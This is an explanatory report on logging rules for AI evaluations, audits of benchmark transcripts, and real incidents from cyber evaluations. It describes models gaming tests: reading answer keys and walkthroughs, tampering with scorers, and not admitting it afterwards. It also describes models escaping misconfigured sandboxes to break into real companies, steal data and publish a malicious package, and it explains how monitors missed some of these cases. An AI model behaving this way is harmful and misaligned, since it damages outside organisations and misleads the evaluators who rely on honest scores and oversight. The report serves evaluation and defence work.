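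Federal policy on private evaluation environments is voluntary for now. Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, sets up a classified benchmarking process for frontier models and a voluntary scheme for early access. It does not authorise mandatory licensing or government clearance before release, according to *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* in ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication on legal evidence.

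Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, to evaluate those models. The evaluation must include conducting and documenting adversarial tests to find and reduce systemic risks. The article does not list the records that count as documentation, so a provider could read it as requiring a report on the testing, a full set of logs, or something in between.

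The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers may sign to help show that they comply, is more specific. Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result reflects the model rather than a fault in the test. For a cyber evaluation, the provider has to rule out a broken target, a faulty scorer and a leaked answer, which is hardly possible without transcripts and scoring logs. External validity means the result holds under real-world conditions, so the record should state which safeguards were off. Reproducibility is the closest match to the clause New York dropped, and it requires the same saved configuration.

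### Guidance for benchmark evaluators

Outside testers can find more detailed logging instructions in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published in July 2026. The instructions are voluntary. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its advice builds on NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark evaluations.

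The network tells evaluators to keep full logs because summary scores are not enough. The logs should include the model's inputs and outputs and its interactions with the environment. If another model grades the answers, evaluators should keep the grader's logs too. They should also record the model version, the provider, the commit hash of the code, and the settings for the model, prompts and scoring. The network warns that without these details, later readers may be unable to interpret the logs or reproduce the results.

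Evaluators should also tag each log as part of a debugging run, a development run or the final test. Tags help with counting attempts. Without them, an evaluator could move a lucky debugging run into the final results, or dismiss a failed final run as debugging, and a reader of the logs would have trouble noticing.

The network also covers elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings to bring out what a model can do. Evaluators should record which settings they tried, which they discarded, and why they chose the final ones. As a starting point, the network suggests tuning on 70–80% of the test items and reporting results only on a separate 20–30%. An outsider needs the tuning history to check that the two sets were kept separate. Evaluators should also document whether safeguards were on or off and why, and describe any attempts to bypass them.

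The network's document excludes red-team testing and evaluations of agents, although it says many of the same practices apply to agent evaluations. For problems specific to agents, such as sandbox configuration, it refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and to a protocol from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. The logging advice applies reasonably well to the transcript of a cyber run, but it does not mention packet captures, the victim's system logs, message digests or chain of custody, and it sets no retention period. The document also does not say which practices a tester with a small budget should prioritise.

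NIST's 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, written for conventional security testing, includes a template for rules of engagement, the permissions and limits that the parties agree on before a test. According to tairc, the template covers scope, authorised access, incident handling, data handling and reporting, and the responsible people sign it. For AI evaluations, tairc proposes adding the model version, guardrails, connected tools, memory and sampling settings. Under this proposal, testers would also write the scoring rule before they know the results, and record as a limitation any component that the provider does not disclose.

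The tairc proposal is an essay with no official standing, but signed rules of engagement would help to interpret a transcript. If an agent scans a server that the prompt never mentions, the transcript shows the scan but not whether the server's owner had agreed to it, which the rules would establish.

### Anthropic's practices for outside testers

Anthropic introduced its own rules for testers after Claude models reached real computer systems from a contractor's misconfigured test environment. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) lists practices for every organisation that tests Anthropic's pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. The practices apply in full to cyber evaluations that use the tester's own harness, sandbox or agents. They do not apply to customers who use models with the normal safeguards. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally.

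By default, a cyber evaluation should run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access except a connection to the model's API. The API keys should stay outside the sandbox. The practices require testers to verify this configuration before every evaluation. They don't require testers to save a record of the check, though one would later help an analyst interpret an empty network log.

Before the real runs, the tester should also have the model examine the sandbox configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The model should have no internet access during this trial, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. Anthropic recommends testing at length because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs, and a weakness that an agent rarely finds may well turn up in one of them.

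Testers should also confirm that each task is solvable. When a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents often look for other routes and are more likely to leave the permitted scope. Running a stored solution script, like those the UK AI Security Institute uses to check its own tasks, would confirm that the task can be solved and leave a record that it worked on the day of the test.

Each prompt should state the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. Anthropic wants these limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access". Instructions also make transcripts easier to interpret. If an agent visits a real website after being told not to access the internet, it has clearly violated the instruction. But if the prompt says there is no internet access and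 the connection is open, the agent may conclude that the site is part of the simulation. Reviewers then can't tell from the transcript whether it ignored a limit or believed the prompt.

During the run, a program or another model should continuously monitor the agent's thinking, actions and network activity. The monitor needs a description of the exercise's scope. If the agent goes beyond that scope, the monitor should alert a human and end the run.

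A monitor can read network traffic as it passes without saving any of it, so if the monitor misses an intrusion, the data investigators need may no longer exist. Outside testers may also have little of a model's reasoning to monitor, because Anthropic's API withholds the raw chain of thought. The practices do not specify whether testers receive fuller access.

Anthropic's published text does not specify a retention period, which artifacts to save, or whether the tester or Anthropic keeps the logs. The company says it will refine the guidance with its partners, and it agrees on exceptions with testers whose evaluations need the internet. Anthropic has asked testers to commit to the practices, but outsiders cannot tell what happens if a tester breaks them. ComplexDiscovery notes that public reporting on the incidents does not disclose the contracts between the AI companies and their evaluators.

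### OpenAI's commitments after the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, published in August 2026, includes a plan to monitor every workload in the company's research systems in which a model has tools, including training and evaluations. The monitors examine the available reasoning, the tool actions and longer sequences of activity for signs of deception, cheating, data theft or sabotage. Previously, the company monitored its models' chains of thought mainly when staff used the models for coding.

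Under the plan, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also developing a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

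OpenAI claims its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is encouraging, but OpenAI made it already knowing the details of the incident. The monitor might do worse on an attack that looks different.

Other parts of the plan cover activity outside the transcript. OpenAI is setting a common baseline for monitoring account permissions, networks and the systems that manage workloads. It is adding sensors on host machines to detect unusual activity, such as a program gaining extra privileges. It is also adding tripwires, and automated probes to check whether the controls work. These measures could supply much of the evidence that a harness does not record, if OpenAI stores the output and can match it to individual runs.

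The company is also developing tools to halt all evaluations of a given type, and a protocol for incidents in which a model misbehaves. The protocol will define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams respond, and who may pause work, isolate systems, notify affected parties or approve a restart.

But stopping an agent quickly can destroy evidence. If shutting down an evaluation also deletes its container, investigators lose the short-lived evidence that Brezinski and Killalea tell them to collect first. OpenAI's plan does not specify what responders should copy before a shutdown or how long they should keep logs. The company's responders have some experience preserving evidence, since they kept the storage of a compromised package server when they took it offline in early July.

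The plan is a public promise that no outside body enforces. But if OpenAI included the plan's measures in the framework that New York requires, then from 2027 the state's attorney general could act on a breach.

### Preserving evidence for a lawsuit

If an agent attacks someone's computer, the owner may sue, and an American court may then ask what happened to the logs. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) covers the loss of electronic information. ComplexDiscovery explains that once an organisation reasonably anticipates litigation, its duty to preserve evidence may cover agent and evaluation logs.

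The rule applies if a party had a duty to preserve information, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to keep it, and cannot restore or replace it through further discovery (the process of obtaining evidence from other parties and outsiders). The court may then order measures to repair the harm, generally after finding that the loss hurt the other side's case. The harshest sanctions, such as judgment against the party that lost the information, require a finding that it intended to deprive the other side of it.

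Suppose an evaluator routinely deletes packet captures after three weeks. If it has no reason to expect a lawsuit, the rule doesn't cover these deletions. But if it learns in the second week that an agent entered a real company's network, it should stop the deletion at once. Somebody has to know about the schedule and have the authority to suspend it. If a transcript is lost and the model provider still has its logs, the evaluator might be able to use the request identifiers to replace the transcript from those logs.

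The rule offers little help when nobody notices an intrusion. Anthropic said that neither of the two affected organisations it had contacted had detected its models' activity. Both the evaluator's logs and the victim's may then expire before anyone anticipates a lawsuit. To keep the evidence, an evaluator therefore needs to retain logs for longer than it might take to discover an intrusion, which could be months.

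In a lawsuit, the court decides which logs the other side can obtain by considering whether they are relevant, whether the request is proportionate, and who has possession, custody or control of them. The last question is difficult to settle when the tester, the provider and the victim each hold part of the record. ComplexDiscovery advises organisations to decide on retention periods, ownership and preservation procedures before anyone asks for the records.

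### A proposal for incident investigators

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) address the missing list of records more directly in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. They argue that existing incident reports rely mostly on public information and so omit sensitive but useful material, such as an agent's chain of thought or browsing history. They divide the causes of agent incidents into system factors (such as training data), contextual factors (such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page) and cognitive factors (such as misunderstanding a request).

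To tell these causes apart, they propose that investigators obtain activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. Developers and deployers (the organisations that put agents to use) would keep this information and provide it on request.

The failed download in the previous section shows why activity logs may not be enough. An investigator would also have needed the server configuration and curl's documentation to avoid blaming the agent. The proposal mainly covers agents in everyday use and is not binding, but its categories fit cyber evaluations well.

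### The requirements compared

| Text | Force | What it requires | Retention | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, 2025 version | None now; the 2026 amendment repeals it | Tests and results in enough detail to replicate the procedure | Deployment plus five years | Transcripts; a regulator's right to see test records |
| RAISE Act, 2026 version | Binding on frontier developers from January 1, 2027 | Frameworks, summaries of assessments, short incident reports | Five years for redacted information | Test logs and replication details |
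| California's SB 53 | Binding on frontier developers | The same frameworks and transparency reports as New York | Five years for redacted information | Test logs and replication details |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding on providers of models with systemic risk | Documentation of adversarial testing; the voluntary Code adds validity and reproducibility | No period in Article 55 | A list of records in Article 55 |
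| International Network guidance | Voluntary | Full task and grader logs, versions, code commit, settings, purpose of each run | None | Red-team testing, network captures, custody |
| Anthropic's practices | A commitment that Anthropic asks of testers; contracts not public | Checks of isolation and solvability, escape tests, written scope, live monitoring | None | A list of artifacts; who keeps the logs |
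| OpenAI's plan | The company's own commitment | Monitoring of reasoning, actions and infrastructure; escalation and shutdown | None | Which evidence to copy before a shutdown |
| Federal Rule 37(e) | Binding in US federal civil cases | Reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic information | From when a party anticipates litigation | Any duty to create logs |
| Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan | Proposal | Activity logs, system documentation and access, tool information | Retention, for investigators to request | Legal force |

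## Auditing benchmark transcripts for wrong scores

Evaluators who keep the transcripts can use them to check the scores. A person or a language model reads what the agent did in each run and judges whether the pass or fail reflects the agent's ability. Such audits have found some scores that were too low and others that were too high.

### How scores mislead

Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of logs from prominent agent benchmarks, grouped the problems they found, and checked the groups against published reports from other testers. Their taxonomy covers four mistakes a reader might make about a score.

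| Mistaken conclusion | Causes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is more skilled than it really is | Looking up answers; shortcuts; tampering with the test software | Agents fixing old bugs in the benchmark SWE-bench read later versions of the code in its version history |
| The agent is less skilled than it really is | Deliberate underperformance; missing or broken tools; grading errors; refusals | Overly strict limits on numerical answers led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench |
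| The score predicts performance in ordinary use | Limits of the harness; small budgets; recurring obstacles such as pop-ups; partial progress that earns no credit; poor quality in correct answers | Software maintainers would reject about half of the passing SWE-bench solutions |
| A capable agent is safe to use | Costly actions; broken rules; dangerous reasoning | Web agents violated policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed |

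The taxonomy shows what can go wrong but not how often, because the researchers were collecting examples. How a problem is classified depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. A small token limit makes a cyber benchmark's score too low if the benchmark is meant to measure general attacking skill. If it is meant to measure only how the agent performs under that limit, the score is right but may not predict what an attacker with more money could do.

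Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark has to predict behaviour elsewhere, so it matters whether a success would survive a small change in the environment. This answers the possible objection that a shortcut is itself a skill, and one a real attacker would use. The argument is persuasive for CTFs, because an attacker won't find a published solution for a company's private network, as they might for last year's puzzle.

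The researchers also propose four principles for an audit. The auditor should first choose the claim to test, because that choice determines which errors matter. In a search for a rare dangerous act, such as an attack on a real company, people can check the few alarms by hand, so avoiding misses matters most. An estimate of how much a behaviour changes the score needs both few misses and few false alarms.

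The auditor should then confirm that the log contains the information needed to answer the question. Next, the auditor reads examples to narrow a broad question into a rubric, a written procedure for labelling transcripts. People should check the labels, preferably on transcripts that were not used to write the rubric. Finally, the auditor should compare the labels with the outcomes, because cheating hardly inflates the score if nearly all of it occurs in failed runs.

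### Flawed tasks in τ-Bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues applied these principles to τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark from the company Sierra in which an agent handles airline customer service. A second model plays the customer, and the agent must look up and change bookings in a database while following a policy document. The researchers used runs by 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

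The benchmark's usual measure, pass^k, estimates how often an agent would succeed in all of k attempts at a task. If an agent succeeded in c of n recorded runs, the estimate for five attempts is the number of ways to choose five successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose any five, or C(c,5)/C(n,5). The benchmark averages this over the tasks. The measure is strict. An agent with a 90% chance of success in each independent run has only a 59% chance of five successes in a row. (Google DeepMind's CTF rule, which required one success in ten, was lenient by comparison.)

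To find flawed tasks, the researchers first looked for tasks with success rates below 5% and tasks that stronger agents failed relatively more often. They used these patterns to write a rubric for two AI judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each failed run, a judge checked whether the agent had obeyed the policy and reasonably followed the customer's instructions. If the agent had, the judge looked for a fault in the answer key, the database or the instructions. The researchers then checked each task themselves.

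The researchers found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a booking when the policy did not allow it. Another eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and the remaining eight had database or grading errors. When they excluded all 25 tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The original score is 48% below the corrected one, which is the basis for their statement that the benchmark "under-elicited" performance by nearly 50%. The term is a little misleading, since elicitation normally means getting better work out of a model, and here only the set of tasks changed. An average of 20.8% over 50 tasks is equivalent to 10.4 solved tasks, and 40.0% over 25 tasks is equivalent to 10. The flawed tasks had therefore contributed almost no successes, and removing them halved the denominator.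 Nobody knows how the agents would have done on repaired versions of those tasks, which might be harder or easier than the rest.

The correction also mostly fixes scores that were too low, because the rubric covered only failed runs and could not identify a task that passed agents for bad work.

A second analysis covered how agents responded to pressure from customers. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to push the agent to break the policy, which makes τ-Bench partly an adversarial test. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

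### CAISI's search for cheating

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, searched transcripts from its past evaluations for scores inflated by cheating (Hamin and Edelman, 2025, *Cheating on AI agent evaluations*). It looked for solution contamination, in which the agent gets information that improperly reveals the answer, and grader gaming, in which the agent satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the intended task.

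CAISI had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it built a review tool on the Inspect framework. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three different models reviewed each transcript. Each model received the original score, the intended solution, and a rubric of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. For any suspected cheating, it gave a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification, and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI averaged the confidence scores and reported detections that averaged at least 5. People then confirmed every successful case that CAISI reported.

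On Cybench, a set of 40 CTF challenges from past competitions, CAISI found agents using their shell and Python tools to search for published walkthroughs. GPT-5 solved challenges this way three times and o3 once. In one transcript, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for "HTB", the letters the flag began with, and submitted the result. CAISI found no cases of the other models it checked, including Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1, solving a challenge this way.

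Agents could also cheat on Cybench without the internet. CAISI found that one task's configuration file accidentally contained a solution string, and agents read it. Finding files is ordinary work in a CTF, so only a reviewer who knows where the flag is supposed to be can recognise this as a leak.

Successful cheating accounted for at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs. On SWE-bench Verified, the figures were 0.1% for looking up newer code and 0.2% for disabling checks in the code. On CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, where the agent must exploit a particular software flaw, the figure was 4.8%. In one CVE-Bench run, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit the flaw to trap a server in an endless loop, but instead kept sending random data until the server stopped responding. The run passed because the scorer checked only whether the server was down.

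The overall percentages don't show the large differences between models. CAISI reused old data, with different models and numbers of runs for each benchmark, so the 0.3% for Cybench averages two models that found walkthroughs with many that did not. Failed attempts were much more common than successes. Every model tried to guess a flag on at least one Cybench task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right.

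CAISI now runs coding tests offline, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. Its cyber tests allow the agent to install software packages and reach approved sites, because CAISI had seen legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation or consulting a database of factored numbers.

CAISI also rewrote unclear prompts. Its Cybench prompt had not forbidden looking up walkthroughs, so some of the behaviour CAISI labelled cheating broke no stated rule. The CVE-Bench prompt was too strict and forbade looking up any further information about the flaw. The new CVE-Bench prompt lets the agent download the target's source code, as a human researcher would, but forbids looking up exploits and states that crashing the server by other means counts as a failure. The rewritten prompts also reduced false alarms from the AI reviewers.

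CAISI recommends publishing transcripts so that others can find mistakes. It had learned from other people's transcripts that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI allowed it. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify whether models should have internet access.

### Kimi K3 and the approved sites

A model restricted to approved sites can still find the answers if one of those sites hosts them. In August 2026, the US company Frontier Security tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, using the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. The model probed its network and found that it could reach the code-hosting site GitHub. It then downloaded the benchmark's repository and read the answer key instead of solving the challenges.

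Early accounts described a leak in the sandbox. According to ComplexDiscovery, Frontier clarified on August 8 that the sandbox had not given the model unrestricted internet access. A list of sites approved for package maintenance blocked most of the web but left GitHub reachable. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the UK institute called Frontier's claims inaccurate and said that users are responsible for configuring Inspect. Frontier's clarification supports the institute on this point. CAISI's policy for cyber tests carries a similar risk if its approved sites include a general code host.

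Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, said the episode suggested that Kimi lacked the internal guardrails of other models. His company sells model evaluations, and one model's behaviour in one sandbox is weak evidence for a comparison. Larger audits have found that models from most of the leading developers cheat when they can.

### Why the reported rates differ

The largest of these audits, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), comes from the security company Dreadnode. It tested 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks, with tools for searching and reading the web. The researchers ran the test with no rule against cheating, with a simple rule against it, and with a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. Without a rule, 21 of the 22 models cheated, and 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) involved cheating.

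The UK AI Security Institute examined five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that all of them sometimes acted outside the task's scope or against its rules. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

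| Audit | What the auditors counted | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman, Cybench | Passes that resulted from cheating | 0.3% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, no rule | Passes with any sign of cheating | 15.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, no rule | Any attempt to cheat | 33.0% |
| AISI, own cyber tasks | Any attempt to cheat | 7.8–14.1%, by model |

Some of the gap between 0.3% and 15.4% probably comes from newer models and the web tools, but the definitions also differ. CAISI counted a pass as cheating only if the cheating led directly to the solution, whereas Kouremetis and colleagues counted any pass in which the agent had cheated at some point, even if the search turned up nothing useful.

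For the same reason, their estimate that cheating inflated some scores by up to five times seems too high. With no rule, GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks, only two of them cleanly, which gives the factor of five. Under the simple rule, it passed eleven, nine of them cleanly. Claude Opus 4.8's clean passes rose from eight out of 19 to all 20 out of 20. These models could evidently solve many of the tasks they had cheated on. Across all the models, the pass rate was almost the same without the simple rule (41.5%) as with it (42.2%), while the rate of clean passes rose from 26% to 36%. Chance accounts for some of the change in any one model, since each ran every task only once per condition.

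Without a rule, agents passed 47% of the runs in which they tried to cheat (78 of 167) and 39% of the other runs (132 of 339), a ratio of 1.2. This ratio does not measure the effect of cheating, because agents may cheat more on tasks they find hard.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

An auditor who finds cheating still has to decide how to score it. METR faced this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human expert time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

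GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others it put exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR (2026) normally counts such runs as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting the cheating runs as successes gives more than 270 hours, and discarding them gives 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours).

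None of these treatments is satisfactory. Counting the runs as failures assumes the model could not have done the work honestly, and the Cybench results suggest this assumption is often wrong. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it may be unable to do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

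METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Instead, it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. METR could tell from the transcripts that the headline number was unreliable, but it would need new runs with the loopholes closed to find the correct one.

### How reliable are the reviewers?

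An AI reviewer can be wrong, so its verdicts on benchmark scores may be unreliable too. Kirgis and colleagues respond that spotting a specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. Their test of the τ-Bench judges partly supports this claim. GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 tasks that the researchers had manually labelled as flawed, but also flagged 12 sound ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 of the flawed tasks and wrongly flagged nine others.

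An evaluator who accepted GPT-5's list would therefore have discarded almost half of the sound tasks. The test was also fairly easy for the judges, because the researchers had refined the rubric using logs from the same benchmark. Human reviewers disagree too, and a separate manual review by Amazon researchers matched the first on 41 of the 50 tasks.

False alarms are a greater problem when cheating is rare. Suppose that 30 of 10,000 transcripts contain cheating, the same rate as in CAISI's Cybench logs, and that an automated reviewer catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The reviewer will flag 27 real cases and about 100 transcripts without cheating, so nearly four in five alarms are false. People can check 127 transcripts in a reasonable time. But they would have trouble finding the three missed cases among the more than 9,800 unflagged transcripts, because a random sample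 of 500 would have only about a 14% chance of including any of them.

UK AISI checked for misses by testing its reviewer on cheating that people had already found. This test probably overstates the reviewer's accuracy because it leaves out cheating that people overlooked, and AISI describes its rates as lower bounds. AISI also manually reviews transcripts for the capability results it publishes.

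Kouremetis and colleagues found that their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, missed evidence of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the transcripts averaged about 111. They added a program that searched every transcript for suspicious patterns, such as a competition's name in a web search or the command `cat /flag`, which prints a file called "flag". The program caught some of what the judge had missed, but it also flagged innocent commands, because an agent may legitimately send `cat /flag` to the target as part of an attack. The judge reconsidered the flagged cases, and a person settled those that remained unresolved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the 22 models under test, and it had the second-lowest cheating rate. The pattern search and human review offer some protection against the judge scoring its own transcripts too leniently.

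A reviewer may also check for too few kinds of cheating. The AI developer Poolside found that all four agent benchmarks in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) were open to cheating through leaked version histories or web searches. It removed the leaked histories, built a judge to detect these strategies, and found no significant cheating after a manual review. This result is much less reassuring about new loopholes than about the known ones.

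Asking the agent whether it cheated doesn't work well. In UK AISI's tests, the models did not consistently admit it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Their chains of thought often did not mention the cheating either. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for those actions, and the institute left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this analysis because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

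Reviewers cannot find evidence that the harness did not log. If Kimi K3 had downloaded a script that fetched the answer key, the transcript might have shown only the script's name and output. A careful human reviewer would then have marked the run as valid. An AI judge that did the same would have looked accurate, because its verdicts are compared with labels that people assign from the same incomplete transcripts.

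## Searching stored runs for unnoticed intrusions

Evaluators can also search old transcripts for unnoticed attacks on real computers. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic responded by searching its past cyber evaluations and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations.

### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

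Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the start of the search to July 23. That day the company found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents in six runs, the earliest from April. It notified the affected organisations on July 27. The two organisations it reached had not detected the activity.

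The search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have obtained internet access. Six of 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, or 0.004%. This rate is a poor guide to how dangerous the faulty setup was. All six runs used an environment from Irregular, a company that builds and runs cyber evaluations for AI developers, and Anthropic does not say how many of the other runs used it. If 1,000 runs in total used that environment, its rate would be 0.6%.

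Anthropic's earlier checks were unlikely to find incidents that occurred in so few runs. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations live but says it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If an incident occurred in a single run, a random 5% sample, for example, would have a 5% chance of including that run. If it occurred in four runs, the sample would have about a 19% chance of including at least one of them.

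### The fourth incident

In August, while assembling transcripts for an outside review by METR, Anthropic noticed another set of runs with internet access that the July search had missed. This set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

In all four incidents, the model was working on a CTF challenge from the same evaluation partner. The prompt said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts said which systems the model was allowed to attack.

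| Model | Runs | What the model did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into a third party's machine, gained administrator access with a password from a file, and read one person's personal information | The token budget ran out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted a user account | The company's system stopped responding |
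| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and used credentials from one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security vendor's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 addresses after its own target shut down, and broke into one unrelated system | The model recognised a real company and stopped attacking it |

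For Opus 4.7, the table gives the most aggressive of the four runs, which is the one Anthropic studied most closely.

Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so there was time to intervene. The January run also contained an obvious warning sign. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it the same network address as another machine. It tried to abort because it could no longer solve the challenge, but a fault in Anthropic's harness made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times. A simple search for failed abort commands would probably have flagged this transcript without anyone having to judge whether the targets were real.

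### The scan of 481 million transcripts

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,400 times as many as in July. The new set included transcripts from non-cyber evaluations, reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks), and sub-agents. The first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) flagged in that stage. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

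The seven affected runs are fewer than one in a million of the 9.2 million escalated transcripts. If Claude wrongly flagged just 0.1% of those transcripts, people would have about 9,200 false alarms to read. Anthropic does not report how many transcripts Claude flagged or how many were read by people.

This kind of search finds an incident only if the searched set includes the run, the first stage flags it, and the reviewer recognises it. If the chances of these steps are c, f and r, each given that the earlier steps succeeded, the chance of finding the incident is c × f × r. If c and f are 95% and r is 90%, the search finds about 81% of incidents.

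The July search missed the January run because that run was outside the set it covered. This made c zero for that run, so a better reviewer would not have helped. Anthropic says it relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent looks through the data, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. There is no sign that the July search examined a serious intrusion and dismissed it, although the evidence for this is mainly that the later scan found no more.

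Catching the four known incidents was not a demanding test of the later scan. A scan with only a 70% chance of catching each serious incident, independently of the others, would still catch all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the scan, so they are probably easier for it to catch than an unknown incident of a different kind. For instance, the first stage could miss a script that never prints the address it contacts.

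The phrase "similar or worse severity" does not rule out less severe cases. In a separate check of recent internal evaluations, Anthropic found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to the compromise of an outside system.

### Testing the monitors on the recorded attacks

Anthropic used the transcripts of the first three incidents to test whether its monitors would have caught them.

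| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, applied to the actions alone | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Would have blocked 66% of actions | Would have blocked 55% | Would have blocked 7% |
| Offline monitor | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged the incident, but only because the model had written about the harm |

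The cyber classifiers are filters that stop customers from using Claude for attacks. When their input included the prompt, they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, because the prompt describes an offensive exercise. They also flagged many actions the models took before reaching the public internet. This behaviour is right for a public product, but the classifiers can't distinguish a permitted attack from a forbidden one, so Anthropic leaves them off in cyber evaluations.

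Auto mode checks an agent's proposed actions and denies those that look dangerous. The agent keeps running and may try something else. In a limited number of experiments, Mythos 5 often tried similar actions after a denial and was blocked again, whereas Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company. Anthropic thinks auto mode would have prevented harm in both cases but might not have stopped the internal research model. That model's transcript looked unusually like an ordinary CTF, and auto mode is instructed to allow intended CTF activity.

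The offline monitor reads transcripts after the event, so its results matter most for retrospective search. A prompted copy of Claude Opus 4.8 reads the transcript first, and a second filter checks what it flags. Anthropic designed the monitor mainly to catch sabotage, but also to catch unusually reckless actions. It would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model had repeatedly written that the internet was simulated, which led the monitor to classify the attack as harmless. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the user messages, tool calls and results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%.

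Removing the reasoning from every transcript could make the monitor miss other incidents. In the internal research model's run, the monitor flagged none of the tool calls or their results, and it would probably have missed the incident if the model had not noticed the harm and described it. An evaluator could run the monitor on each transcript with and without the reasoning, and send the transcript to a person if the monitor flags either version. This would cost about twice as much and produce more false alarms, but it would have caught all three incidents.

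Anthropic also has a new live monitor for sandbox escape attempts and unexpected internet access. The company says the monitor reliably catches the behaviour in the incidents, but this was a lenient test because Anthropic built the monitor in response to them.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

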